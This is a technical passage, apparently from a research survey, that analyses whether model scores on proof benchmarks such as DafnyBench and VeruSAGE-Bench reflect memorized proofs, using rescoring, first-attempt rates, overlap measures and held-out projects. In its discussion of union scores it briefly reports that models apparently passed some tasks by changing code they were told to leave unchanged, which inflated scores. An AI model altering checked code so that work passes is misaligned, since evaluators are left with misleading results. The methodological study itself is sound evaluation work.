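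Comparing tasks of similar difficulty reduces the problem. Wu and colleagues did this for SWE-bench Verified, which groups its bugs by how long they should take to fix. To look for signs that a repository was in the model's training data, they gave the model the start of a snippet that recurs in the repository and checked whether the model continued it with a rare word that is hard to guess from context. They then checked whether the bug's fix was still in the repository at the training cutoff.

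The researchers tested the method on three open models whose training data they could inspect. It scored about 0.9, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect separation of exposed and unexposed tasks. For the commercial models, the first step found evidence of every repository in the benchmark, so the researchers used the second step, based on dates and repository history, to choose which tasks to remove.

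The results for the ten highest-scoring systems, with changes relative to each system's original score, were:

| Estimated time to fix | Tasks before | Tasks after | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 48–57 | From a 0.7% rise to a 13.6% drop |
| 15–60 minutes | 261 | 79–91 | From a 2.1% rise to a 3.4% drop |
| 1–4 hours | 42 | 21–25 | From a 20.0% to a 28.6% drop |

Wu and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memorization on harder bugs. They found the same pattern in a Java benchmark, where scores fell by about 40% on medium tasks and 20% on easy ones.

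The evidence from the hardest group in the table is weak. One system based on Claude 4 Sonnet fixed 14 of the original 42 bugs and 6 of the 25 left after the exposed tasks were removed, so its success rate fell by 28%. If it had fixed two more of those 25, the rate would have fallen by only 4%. All ten systems show a large drop, but their results aren't independent, because they attempted the same bugs and seven of them use Claude 4 models. The drops also don't rise steadily with difficulty, since they are larger for the easiest bugs than for the middle group.

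The estimated effect was much smaller for newer models. The best system built on GPT-4, a 2023 model, lost 42.5% of its overall score. The Doubao-Seed system and the best GPT-5 system, both built on 2025 models, lost 5.2% and 10.3%. This may mean that newer models depend less on remembered fixes, but exposed tasks that the method failed to detect could also hide part of the effect.

All of this evidence is about bug fixing, and the size of the effect may be different for proofs. SWE-bench Verified uses popular software libraries, which training data may contain many times over, while much of DafnyBench appears to be coursework. It makes sense to report the rescored results on proof benchmarks separately by difficulty, because a small overall drop could hide a large one on the few tasks that are hardest to solve by reasoning.

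Rescoring DafnyBench for a current model is difficult because dates don't identify any group of tasks that were clearly absent from its training data. A tester could instead remove the programs that verify without any annotations, then compare programs with many copies in open collections to programs with few or none. The tester would need to match the two groups on difficulty, for instance by the number and type of annotations they need. The comparison would show whether wider exposure goes with higher scores, but not what the model would score without exposure.

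Developers who train their own models can exclude tasks more precisely. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) used three of the projects in VeruSAGE-Bench to make training examples, then left all 289 tasks from those projects out of its evaluation. This removed the overlap with the added training data. Ruling out exposure to the other 560 tasks would also require knowing what the starting model was trained on.

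## Working out how much of a score recall could explain

A tester who doesn't know which proofs were in a model's training data can still work out a limit on how many passes recall could explain. The limit depends on how many tasks Dafny solves with no annotations and how many the model solves before it receives an error message.

### Subtracting the tasks that need no annotations

Recall can't explain a pass on the programs that Dafny verifies without annotations, which Loughridge and colleagues put at 26.9% of DafnyBench. A more informative figure than the raw score is the share of the other 73.1% that a model solves:

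> corrected score = (score − 26.9) / 73.1

The correction lowers the best 2024 score, Claude 3 Opus's 67.8%, to 40.9 / 73.1, or about 56%. The best 2026 score on the full benchmark falls from 92.7% to 65.8 / 73.1, or about 90%. Weak models' scores fall the most. CodeLlama-7b, a small open model, drops from 28.0% to 1.5%. Loughridge and colleagues report that it sometimes copied out programs that already verified, but failed to add annotations where Dafny needed them.

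The corrected score is the largest share of the tasks needing a proof that a model could have solved by recall. For Claude 3 Opus that share is 56%, though it may have recalled far fewer proofs. Scores have since risen to as high as 90%, so recall could explain more of the results today than it could when scores were middling in 2024.

The formula assumes that the model passes every task that needs no annotations, but it may fail some of them. The DafnyBench prompt asks for the strongest possible annotations, and a program that already verifies will fail if the model adds a false invariant. If Claude 3 Opus broke one in ten of these programs, it must have solved nearly 60% of those that need annotations. A tester who has the result for each task can avoid the assumption by scoring only the programs that need annotations.

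The 26.9% is also slightly uncertain. It was measured with Dafny 4.3.0, while most later tests used version 4.11.0, which may verify a few more or fewer programs. *DafnyPro* reports that 70 of the 782 stripped programs didn't compile, because the method for deleting annotations had damaged their code. Some of these might need no annotations once repaired. If that were true of all 70, the baseline would be about 36%, and DafnyPro's corrected score, which used repaired files, would fall from 81% to about 78%. So the correction is accurate to within a few points.

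Many of the remaining tasks need less annotation than the amount of deleted text suggests. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested each original annotation against the stripped program and found that about two thirds already follow from the code and specification, including every annotation in most DafnyBench programs.

That is many more programs than the 27% that verify unaided, probably because Dafny may be able to prove an assertion but still need someone to write it down. *DafnyPro* gives the example `assert a[..] == a[..a.Length]`, which says that an array's contents are the same as the slice running to its full length. This is obvious, but Dafny couldn't finish the proof without that line. A model can learn such tricks from any Dafny code that uses arrays, so it doesn't need to remember the particular file.

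### How scores rose from 2024 to 2026

| Year | Source | Model | Attempts | Score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Loughridge and colleagues | Claude 3 Opus | 10 | 67.8% | 56% |
| 2025 | Bursuc and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 | 10 | 89.2% | 85% |
| 2026 | *DafnyPro* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 86.2% | 81% |
| 2026 | Breen and colleagues | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Up to 20 | 92.7% | 90% |

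The first two rows are the closest to a like-for-like comparison. Bursuc and colleagues kept the original programs, prompts and pass criteria, and Tan, who worked on the re-run, argues that the rise therefore measures progress in the models. But the team also used a newer version of Dafny and doubled the limit on answer length to about 8,200 tokens. Some models still ran past the new limit, which the team blames for GPT-5 scoring only 72.0%, well below Claude Sonnet 4 at 85.2%.

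The same paper's abstract describes the progress as a rise from 68% to 96%, but the second figure is the union of the models' results, meaning the share of tasks that at least one model solved (96.8% in the results table). The comparable figure for 2025 is 89.2%. A union can be much higher than any single model's score. If two models each solve 80 out of 100 tasks and have no failures in common, their union is 100%. The union also combines what the models remember, so if each remembers different proofs, it counts them all.

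The union figure also suggests that some passes involved changes to the code. The union is 757 tasks, but by *DafnyPro*'s count only 712 of the stripped programs compile. So in at least 45 solved tasks, a model must have fixed a file that didn't compile. It may have restored a deleted annotation or changed lines it was told to leave alone. *DafnyPro* argues that altered code inflated earlier scores.

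DafnyPro scored lower than the 2025 re-run because it used an older model and a stricter checker. It scored about 16 points higher than the same model in a plain loop of attempts and error messages. The model's weights, and so its memory, were identical in both setups. About 10 of those points came from a short list of general proof hints, and 3.6 from repairing the broken files. Another 3.2 came from pruning, in which the system deletes any invariant that Dafny can't prove and checks the program again. A word-for-word copy of a working proof would need no pruning, so verbatim recall is unlikely to explain the passes gained from pruning.

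The latest result, from October 2026, covers only 129 of the benchmark's tasks. Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 up to 20 turns on each task. Opus 4.7 solved 95.4% (123 tasks) and Sonnet 4.6 solved 90.7%. At AxDafny's rate of 92.7%, a model would solve about 120, so the difference between AxDafny and Opus 4.7 could easily be chance. Ma and colleagues kept these tasks out of their own model's training data, but Claude may have seen them in training because the programs had been public for years.

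Ma and colleagues also ran a version that deletes the code along with the annotations. The Claude models did slightly better on it than when the code was left in, with 97.6% for Opus 4.7 and 92.7% for Sonnet 4.6 on 124 tasks. This is some evidence against recall, because the models should have done worse if they needed the surrounding code to trigger their memory of the annotations. But a model that writes its own code can choose code that is easy to prove, and it might also remember the whole program.

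### What first attempts show

The first-attempt rate is the share of tasks that a model solves with its first answer, before it receives any verifier errors. The table below shows this rate next to the final score, with the corrected figures in brackets.

| Model | First attempt | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Best models of 2024 | About 54% (37%) | 67.8% (56%) |
| GPT-5.5, low reasoning setting | 54.1% (37%) | 85.3% (80%) |
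| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning setting | 54.6% (38%) | 88.9% (85%) |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 68.5% (57%) | 92.7% (90%) |

The 2024 figures come from Loughridge and colleagues and the rest from Breen and colleagues, whose AxDafny system produced the final scores.

These figures support an argument against wholesale verbatim recall. A model that had memorized nearly all of DafnyBench should solve nearly all of it on the first attempt, because the stripped program is a strong cue and a correct proof needs no corrections from error messages. On the first attempt, Gemini-3.1-Pro solved only about 57% of the tasks that need annotations, and GPT-5.5 about 38%. Both then solved roughly three quarters of their failed tasks in later attempts.

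The comparison over time supports the same conclusion. By 2026 the benchmark and its answers had been online for two years, yet GPT-5.5 had about the same first-attempt rate as the best models in 2024. Its whole advantage came from later attempts. Loughridge and colleagues found that the 2024 models levelled off at about 65% after about five attempts, and suggested that they made poor use of Dafny's error messages. GPT-5.5 gained more than 30 points through AxDafny, mostly in the first five rounds. Not all of this gain is due to error messages, because AxDafny also keeps notes on earlier attempts and has a second model review the answers.

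Another result from Breen and colleagues is hard to explain by verbatim recall. When they let GPT-5.5 add its own lemmas, its final score rose from 88.9% to 92.0%, or by about 24 tasks. DafnyBench deletes only assertions and invariants, so the original proofs never need a new lemma. If the extra passes depended on new lemmas, those proofs differed from the originals.

Training can also improve repair without improving first answers. Ma and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on other DafnyBench tasks and compared its behaviour on the 129 test tasks early and late in training. The share it solved with its first submission fell slightly, from 46.8% to 42.9%, while the share of failed first submissions that it later put right rose from 42.9% to 47.2%. (A first submission isn't quite a first attempt, since this model could consult the verifier before submitting.)

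### Why first-attempt rates can mislead

Recall could look like success from feedback if Dafny has changed since the remembered proof was written. The model would reproduce the original annotations, get an error, and fix the one line that the new version rejects. This probably explains little here, because Ma and colleagues keep only programs whose original proofs pass in their setup, which uses Dafny 4.11.0, and all 782 passed. A model could still have memorized an older copy of a file that no longer verifies.

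Prompts and settings are a more serious problem. In the 2024 tests, Claude 3 tended to add explanations that stopped the program compiling, so Loughridge and colleagues had to change its prompt. A model can fail for a reason like this even if it has memorized the proof. Asking for the strongest possible annotations may also lead a model to add invariants beyond those it has memorized, and a single false one makes the proof fail. Because Breen and colleagues used a different prompt and different models, the matching 54% scores in 2024 and 2026 may be partly coincidence.

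Partial recall can also help with repair. In the Sum example, a model might recall the formula for s but not the bounds on i. Its first answer would fail, the error would point to the loop, and the model would only have to add one standard line. The success would appear to come from the verifier's feedback, although the model had recalled the harder half of the proof.

Repeated attempts give a model more chances to recall a proof, even if the feedback is useless. A model's output is usually partly random, so it might produce a half-remembered proof in only one answer out of five. Over ten independent attempts, its chance of producing that proof at least once would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A tester could measure this effect by comparing ten attempts without error messages to ten attempts with them. None of the DafnyBench results above include that control, so the gain after the first attempt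 can't be credited entirely to reasoning about errors.

Finally, the first attempts may include recalled proofs. Immediate verbatim recall could explain anywhere from none to roughly all of Gemini-3.1-Pro's 57%. Gemini's 14-point lead over GPT-5.5 could come from better reasoning or better memory.

A high first-attempt success rate doesn't prove recall either. *DafnyPro* trained two small open models from the Qwen family on DafnyBench proofs and tested them on 197 programs left out of that training. First-attempt success rose by 23% for one model and 13% for the other, probably because the models had become better at writing annotations in general.

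Together, the first-attempt rates make it very unlikely that these models recite most of DafnyBench. But the models could still be recalling a substantial minority of the proofs verbatim, or recalling and adapting many more.

### Why success falls as programs get longer

Loughridge and colleagues sorted the programs by length into groups of nearly equal size, and then did the same by the number of characters of deleted annotations. Success fell as either measure increased. We would expect this decline if models worked out the annotations, since longer proofs are harder to work out, but we would also expect it if models recalled them.

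Suppose a model works out each necessary annotation correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. It will get every annotation right in about 90% of programs that need two, but in only about 60% of programs that need ten. The same calculation applies to a model that recites each annotation correctly 95% of the time. Long programs may also have fewer copies online than short textbook exercises, which would make them harder to memorize.

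Other causes add to the decline. The 2024 tests limited each answer to 4,096 tokens. The longest DafnyBench program has 28,736 characters, which is at least 7,000 tokens at a typical three or four characters each, so no model could have returned the whole program, even if it had memorized the proof. A larger share of short programs also probably needs no annotations. Dafny verifies 44% of the translated Python exercises without annotations, but only 20% of the programs from GitHub.

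A better test would use the redundant annotations that Ma and colleagues identified. It would compare tasks that need the same number of annotations but whose original proofs contain different numbers of redundant ones. The redundant annotations give a model that recites the original proof more chances to make a mistake, but they shouldn't affect the success of a model that works out its own proof, since it never has to write them. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for DafnyBench.

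## Checking whether a model reproduces the original annotations

A tester can look for recall in what a model writes by comparing its proofs with the originals, or by asking it for parts of the original file that it could not deduce from the program. Scores and first-attempt rates, which are computed without reading the proofs, only limit how many passes recall could explain.

### Measuring overlap

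A common measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity. Let H be the set of lines that the human authors added and M the set that the model added. Then

> J(H, M) = |H ∩ M| / |H ∪ M|,

which is the number of lines found in both proofs divided by the number of distinct lines found in either. It runs from 0 for proofs with no line in common to 1 for proofs with exactly the same lines.

The human-written lines in Sum are `0 <= i <= n` and `s == i * (i + 1) / 2`. Suppose a model writes `0 <= i <= n`, `2 * s == i * (i + 1)` and, after the loop, `assert i == n`. The two proofs have four distinct lines between them and share one, so the similarity is 0.25. But both use a formula for the sum so far, and the model could have written its version by rewording a remembered copy of the original. A low similarity is therefore evidence against verbatim recall, but not against adapted recall.

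Extra lines also lower the similarity. If a model reproduced both human lines and added six assertions that the proof didn't need, the similarity would be 2/8, which is again 0.25. To tell the two cases apart, a tester can also calculate the share of human lines that appear in the model's proof, which is 50% for the reworded proof and 100% for the padded one.

Another remedy is to remove unneeded lines before comparing. *AutoVerus* presents a tool that deletes one loop invariant at a time and restores it only if Verus can no longer verify the program. A version that also handled assertions would delete `assert i == n` from the model's proof of Sum, which would raise the similarity to 1/3.

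### Overlap in VeruSAGE-Bench

Yang and colleagues measured how much Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs overlapped with the human proofs on 830 VeruSAGE-Bench tasks. The median similarity was 6.5%, and 86% of the model's proofs shared less than a quarter of their lines with the human proof. On the 688 tasks it solved, Sonnet 4.5 added a median of 24 lines, compared with 9 for the human experts.

A 24-line proof that shares two lines with a 9-line original has a similarity of 2/31, or 6.5%. If it contained all nine original lines, the similarity would be 9/24, or 37.5%. So if Sonnet 4.5 had usually reproduced the original and added lines to it, the median should have been several times higher than 6.5%. This rules out routine verbatim recall. It is also evidence against lookup, which the team had tried to prevent by running the agent in containers without the project's proofs.

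The model failed at least 142 of the 830 tasks. Low overlap is unsurprising on those tasks, and recall could not have raised the score there. Excluding them would not change the conclusion, because even if every failed attempt had low overlap, about 83% of the successful proofs must still have shared less than a quarter of their lines with the original.

Sonnet 4.5 writes long proofs partly because it can't reliably predict what Verus can prove unaided. In one lemma about sequences, it cited a library lemma that was enough to prove the goal, then added 16 lines of case analysis that Verus didn't need. Yang and colleagues suggest that models often guess which properties might help and rely on Verus to check whether the proof succeeds. The sequence lemma comes from Atmosphere, whose code was not yet public, so the model wrote this way without an original proof to recall.

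The model also used proof by contradiction more often than the experts did, and Verus's special solver for nonlinear arithmetic (where variables multiply each other) less often. In the memory allocator project, the developers used that solver on 11 tasks where Sonnet 4.5 did not. The model failed four of these and solved the other seven using arithmetic lemmas from the standard library. Renaming or rewording the developers' proofs would not replace the solver with library lemmas, so this is some evidence against adapted recall on those seven tasks.

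Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on its first attempt on only 3% of tasks, according to Yang and colleagues, and ran Verus about ten times per task on average. The 3% seems to come from the 21 tasks on which the model ran Verus only once. It may be too low, because the paper also reports that Sonnet 4.5 began every task by running Verus on the unproved file. If the count includes those runs, a model whose first proof was correct would normally have needed two. An agent that can run the verifier freely also has little reason to perfect a proof before checking it. Still, a model that was recalling finished proofs should not have needed ten runs.

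The version of the benchmark without helper lemmas provides another clue. Most of these lemmas were in public repositories, so a model that remembered the original proofs could have restored them. On the 460 affected tasks, deleting the lemma statements lowered Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 71% to 57%, which suggests that the model depended on the statements in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 fell only from 92% to 87%. The smaller drop could reflect better reasoning or better memory. The team did not report overlap for Opus 4.5, the model with the highest score.

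It also does not rule out recall on a minority of tasks. About 116 of Sonnet 4.5's proofs shared at least a quarter of their lines with the original. The model may have recalled some of these, but others probably match by coincidence. If the human proof is a single call to a helper lemma and the prompt includes that lemma's statement, a model can easily write the same line without having seen the proof.

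The model can't have learned Atmosphere's proofs in training, so the overlap on that project could show how much to expect from coincidence. If overlap were equally high on Atmosphere and the public projects, there would be no sign of verbatim recall. Yang and colleagues break down success rates by project, but not overlap. They have released the logs, so another researcher could make the comparison.

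### Comparing individual proofs

Comparing two proofs side by side can reveal more than counting the lines they share. *AutoVerus* makes this comparison for one of its three tasks based on the Verus tutorial. The task is to prove that a Rust function correctly lists the Fibonacci numbers without overflowing a 32-bit integer. The proof needs a lemma that the sequence never decreases (F(i) ≤ F(j) whenever i ≤ j).

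Both proofs of the lemma use induction. The tutorial deals separately with j < 2, i = j and i = j − 1. In the remaining case it applies the lemma to both j − 1 and j − 2, so F(i) is no larger than F(j − 1) or F(j − 2), which add up to F(j). AutoVerus, using GPT-4o, applied the lemma only to j − 1, which gives F(i) ≤ F(j − 1). It then showed that F(j − 1) ≤ F(j), because F(j) is F(j − 1) plus a non-negative number.

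Renaming alone cannot turn one of these arguments into the other, so the model did not simply adapt the tutorial's proof of the lemma. But it could still have remembered from the tutorial that the task needs such a lemma, which may be the harder step. The idea could also have come from AutoVerus's prompt, which includes advice to consider whether a series always increases when fixing an overflow error. AutoVerus reached this proof after several rounds of repair, so the final text may also differ from anything the model recalled at the start.

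Failed proofs can also help show whether a model is recalling the original annotations. In the *DafnyPro* example that needs `assert a[..] == a[..a.Length]`, the failed attempt has sensible loop invariants but lacks this assertion. A model reciting the file would probably have included it. This is only one attempt at one program, but a tester could count how often failed proofs lack a line that recall would have supplied.

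### Asking for text the model could not deduce

Overlap between a model's annotations and the originals is hard to interpret because the program partly determines what a good proof looks like. A memory probe avoids this problem by testing whether the model can reproduce text that could easily have been different, such as the exact wording of a sentence. In one version, masked-span recovery, the tester hides a passage and asks the model to fill it in word for word.

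In *DVBench*, Qian, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method on a benchmark in which agents build test environments for chip designs. They masked two passages in the specifications of each of 60 tasks and asked four models for one best guess at each passage. Of the 120 passages, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered six exactly (5.0%), GPT-6 Astra four (3.3%), Claude Opus 5.5 three (2.5%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash none.

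Qian and colleagues conclude that the risk of contamination is low, but low recovery was to be expected because experts had recently written these specifications for the benchmark. They report no test on text that the models had likely memorized, which would have shown whether the probe can detect memorization. For someone testing Dafny proofs, the result is most useful as a rough baseline for how often models guess hidden passages exactly when they have probably never seen them. The rate here was a few percent, and it may be higher for code, which is more repetitive than prose.

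Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, used comparison groups to deal with guessing. They gave models the text of a bug report and the name of the repository, but no code, and asked which file needed to change. In another test, they supplied the bug report and the file with the relevant functions removed, and asked the model to write those functions. They measured what share of the five-token runs in the model's answer also appeared in the real code. The best results for each group were:

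| Source of the tasks | Correct file named | Overlap with the real function |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 34.9% |
| Other tasks in the full SWE-bench | 71% | 28.7% |
| Mostly newer bug reports from the same repositories | 68% | 18.2% |
| Popular repositories outside SWE-bench | 53% | 13.9% |

The 76% on its own is weak evidence of memorization, since models could name the right file up to 53% of the time for repositories outside the benchmark. Bug reports often mention the broken feature, and files tend to be named after features. The gap between benchmark and outside repositories is stronger evidence, and it persisted when Liang and colleagues excluded reports that mentioned a file path or an import. Even so, some repositories have more predictable file names than others, and a model could have learned how a repository is organized without memorizing a fix.

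The results for whole functions are more convincing. Overlap was almost twice as high for SWE-bench Verified as for the newer bug reports from the same repositories, so general familiarity with the projects can't explain all of the overlap. The Verified tasks could still have more predictable fixes, since human reviewers selected them.

Liang and colleagues also gave models the lines just before each changed piece of code and asked them to continue, which is close to how a model learns in training. The share of tasks in which a model reproduced at least one changed piece exactly ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. They report no comparison group for this test, and a piece may be short enough to guess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached only 12.1%, and they link the rise from there to Claude 4 Opus to greater memorization in more capable models, but more capable models should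 also be better at guessing the next line.

Prefix completion would be easy to run on Dafny files, but a match on standard invariants like those in Sum would prove nothing.

### Using token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it has memorized a text, it should assign high probabilities to that text's tokens, so a tester can look for memorization without asking the model to write anything. But predictable text also gets high probabilities, so a standard loop bound could look memorized in any file.

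Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, propose a method called CoDeC that compares each model with itself. For each item x in a dataset, it measures the average log-probability of the item's tokens. It then places another item from the same dataset in front of x and measures again:

> Δ(x) = average log-probability with the extra item − average log-probability without it.

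The contamination score is the share of items for which Δ(x) is negative. An example from a dataset that is new to the model usually helps by showing the format and style, but if the model has memorized the dataset, the example adds little and may disrupt the memorized sequence. For instance, if adding a second program as an example made the model less confident about 450 of 500 Dafny programs, the score would be 90%.

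Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data. It separated seen from unseen datasets almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 where random guessing would score 0.5. Three older methods scored between 0.76 and 0.90. About 100 items were enough for a stable result. Most unseen datasets had contamination scores below 20%, but some reached 60%. The team treats anything above 80% as a warning sign.

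A high score doesn't prove that the dataset itself was in the training data. Training on rephrased or closely related text can also raise the score, so a model trained on many other Dafny programs might score high on DafnyBench. The score also covers the whole dataset, so it doesn't show which tasks the model has memorized. A tester should therefore compare several models and include a set of new Dafny programs as a control.

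Zawalski and colleagues warn that heavy duplication can distort the score, which is a concern for DafnyBench because many Dafny course exercises resemble each other. A near-copy placed in front of a program would make the program easier to predict and could hide memorization, so the extra program should come from a different repository and solve a different problem. It would also make sense to average the probabilities over the annotation tokens alone, because most of each file is code that is already in the prompt.

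CoDeC needs the model's probabilities for a text the tester supplies. These are available for models with downloadable weights, but companies often don't provide them for commercial models. Zawalski and colleagues note that a tester could estimate them by sampling many answers, though the results would be less precise. For most of the top-scoring models on DafnyBench, asking for the hidden text directly is more practical.

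### A probe for hint-removal tasks

Nobody appears to have published a reproduction probe, direct or probability-based, for DafnyBench or any Verus code. Benchmark builders have mostly argued against memorization by pointing to where their proofs came from. For example, *Vero* (2026) describes a benchmark of verified software in Lean that takes 13 of its 43 projects from Dafny, Verus and Coq (another proof language). Its argument is that no Lean versions of the proofs were public, but a model could still adapt proofs it recalls from the original languages.

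A direct test for DafnyBench should target details that the program doesn't dictate, such as redundant annotations. A tester can find these by deleting annotations one at a time and checking whether the program still verifies. Even careful human proofs contain some; in *AutoVerus*, the human proofs of the Diffy tasks had an average of 12.6 loop invariants, of which 2.0 were unnecessary. DafnyBench probably has many candidates, because Ma and colleagues found that about two thirds of its annotations already follow from the code and specification.

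A line used to test recall should be hard to guess as well as redundant, because some redundant lines are obvious. Suppose the original Sum program also contained `assert 3 * i <= 3 * n` inside the loop. Dafny can verify the program without this line, and few people would think of writing it. If a model produced it from the stripped program, recall would be the most likely explanation. The array assertion in the DafnyPro example would be a poor target because the trick it uses is too common.

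Odd variable names can also serve as targets, but only if they don't appear in the prompt. DafnyBench leaves the program's own variables in the prompt, so the tester would have to hide every occurrence of a name or use names that appear only in the deleted annotations. An invariant about an array often introduces a new variable, as in `forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] >= 0`. The name `k` is too common to be useful, but an unusual name such as `zebra` would be a good target.

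Comments are even more distinctive. A student's file might contain a joke, a spelling mistake or a note about which exercise it answers, and a model couldn't work these out by reasoning about the proof. The tester would have to hide the comments too. Reproducing a comment shows that the model has memorized part of the file, though not necessarily the annotations next to it. Redundant assertions test memory of the proof more directly.

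The prompt should ask for the original text instead of a working proof. Loughridge and colleagues' prompt could produce accidental matches, because it encourages models to write redundant lines. The tester should turn off search and file access, ask about each target in a separate session, and sample several answers in case the model recalls the text only sometimes.

The results also need two comparisons. Asking the same questions about programs written after the training cutoff would show how often the model guesses correctly. Asking about text with many copies online, such as examples from Dafny's tutorial, would show whether the probe can detect memorization. If a model recovered 30 of 100 targets from DafnyBench and 5 of 100 similar targets from new programs, guessing would explain about 5 of the 30, and the model would probably have recalled the other 25.

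Even then, the tester would not know whether recall had raised the score, since the model might be able to prove those programs anyway. A low recovery rate would be harder to interpret. The model might have memorized an invariant but not the comment above it, or might reproduce either one only with a different prompt. A commercial model may also refuse to reproduce published text. Finally, the model might have memorized how the proof works but not its wording, which no test of exact reproduction can detect.

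## Testing models on proofs that were not yet public

Testing a model on proofs that were not public when its training data ended rules out both verbatim and adapted recall of the original annotations. A search for matching text can't rule out adapted recall. The main evidence for Verus comes from Atmosphere, the only project in VeruSAGE-Bench whose code was still private.

### How a held-out comparison works

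The tester runs one model on two groups of tasks. The original annotations of the exposed group may have been in its training data, and those of the held-out group can't have been. If E and H are the model's success rates on the two groups, then

> E − H = r + d.

Here r is the number of percentage points that recall adds on the exposed tasks, and d is the gap the model would show if it had seen neither group. If the exposed tasks are easier, d is positive.

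As with rescoring, a difference in difficulty can look like recall or hide it. Suppose a model solves 80% of the exposed tasks and 70% of the held-out ones. Recall added 10 points if the two groups are equally hard, but nothing if the held-out tasks are harder by enough to explain the whole gap. The comparison measures only the sum of the recall effect r and the difficulty effect d, so any conclusion about recall depends on a separate argument about difficulty.

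New programs often differ from old ones for reasons unrelated to training data. Verifiers improve, so older programs may need fewer annotations than they did when they were written. Yang and colleagues had to leave many functions from older Verus projects out of VeruSAGE-Bench because they no longer needed their annotations. Developers also learn which designs are easy to prove, and later projects may be larger.

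Even without a comparison to older programs, the held-out score estimates how well the model does on programs of that kind when it can't have seen their proofs. A high score therefore shows that the model can do more than recall proofs. The held-out score doesn't show how much recall raised the score on the older programs, since a model can be good at proofs and still remember some of them.

### The results on Atmosphere

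Atmosphere is a microkernel, a small operating system core that leaves jobs such as running device drivers to ordinary programs. Its developers gave Yang and colleagues the code in late November 2025, before releasing it, so that the team could check for memorization. The table shows the results when each model ran as a general coding agent that could call Verus without limit. NRKernel, in the middle column, also comes from an operating system, but its code is public.

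| Model | Atmosphere (157 tasks) | NRKernel (204 tasks) | All 849 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 9% | 14% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 55% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83% | 74% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 91% | 94% |

The last column includes Atmosphere, so the fair comparison is with the other 692 tasks. Sonnet 4.5 proved 688 tasks, about 130 of them from Atmosphere, which leaves 558 of the 692, or 80.6%. Opus 4.5 proved 797, about 146 of them from Atmosphere, so it proved 94.1% of the rest. Sonnet 4.5 did about 2 points better on Atmosphere, the unseen project, than on the public ones, and Opus 4.5 did about 1 point worse.

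These differences are well within what chance could produce. For success rates p₁ on Atmosphere and p₂ on the other tasks, a rough 95% interval for the difference extends this far on either side:

> 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/157 + p₂(1 − p₂)/692 ).

This gives about 7 points for Sonnet 4.5 and about 4 for Opus 4.5. So even if Atmosphere is exactly as hard as the public projects, recall could have added 4 points to Sonnet 4.5's score on the public tasks, or 5 to Opus 4.5's, which would be 30 to 40 tasks. If the difficulty is equal, a larger advantage would be hard to reconcile with the results.

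Most of the uncertainty in these intervals comes from having only 157 held-out tasks, so running the models again would not narrow them much. When Yang and colleagues ran o4-mini three times on 100 random tasks, using a different agent, it scored 41%, 39% and 39%. Cutting Sonnet 4.5's interval from 7 points to 4 would take about 800 held-out tasks.

The formula also understates the uncertainty, because it treats the tasks as independent. All 157 come from one kernel, so a model that handles its design well may solve many of them for the same reason. Projects also vary in difficulty. Sonnet 4.5 proved only 37% of the tasks from a controller for Kubernetes (software that runs applications across many machines), but 100% of those from three other public sources. Its success rates on the eight public groups of tasks have a standard deviation of about 21 points. With that much variation, a score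 of 83% on a single new project is unremarkable. It is also consistent with Atmosphere being fairly easy and recall having raised the public scores by 10 points.

### Whether Atmosphere was easier to prove

NRKernel, a public project of the same kind, is a better comparison than the whole benchmark. It verifies a page table, which maps the memory addresses a program uses to physical locations. Its task files average about 1,200 lines, against 1,300 for Atmosphere, and the human proofs are about equally long. Length matters because success fell as files grew for all four models that Yang and colleagues checked, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.50 (0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one).

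Sonnet 4.5 scored 9 points higher on Atmosphere than on NRKernel, and Opus 4.5 scored 2 points higher. The intervals are about ±8 and ±6 points, respectively, so only Sonnet 4.5's difference is too large for chance to explain easily. If these models relied heavily on remembered proofs, they should have done better on NRKernel, the public project, unless it was much harder.

It may well have been harder. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Atmosphere* that they designed their kernel to keep proofs simple. A page table has four levels. NRKernel describes each level in terms of the next, so a proof has to unfold the definitions one level at a time. Atmosphere keeps a single flat record of all the levels, so a proof can refer to any of them directly. Proving that a new entry leaves the others unchanged takes about 200 lines in NRKernel and 30 in Atmosphere. The page table as a whole has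 13.3 lines of proof per line of code in NRKernel and 4.4 in Atmosphere.

These ratios don't directly measure task difficulty. For Atmosphere, they cover only the page table, whereas the 157 tasks come from across the kernel. NRKernel's higher ratio could also mean that it has more lemmas rather than harder ones, since the average human proof in the benchmark is about as long for both projects. Still, the ratios are a good reason not to treat the two projects as equally difficult.

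Sonnet 4.5's failures on NRKernel give a more direct clue about recall. The project hides many definitions from the modules that use them and supplies lemmas about their properties instead. Yang and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 often produced responses insisting that the hidden definitions were necessary, although the available lemmas were enough. Those definitions and the finished proofs were in a public repository. A model that had memorized the project well would have been able to reproduce the definitions, or at least identify which lemmas the proofs used. So on these tasks the model either had not memorized the project or could not retrieve what it had memorized.

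On the 692 public tasks, o4-mini scored about 19% and GPT-5 about 52%. Their scores on Atmosphere were 10 and 9 points lower, respectively. Both gaps are slightly larger than chance would easily explain, so they could be evidence of recall.

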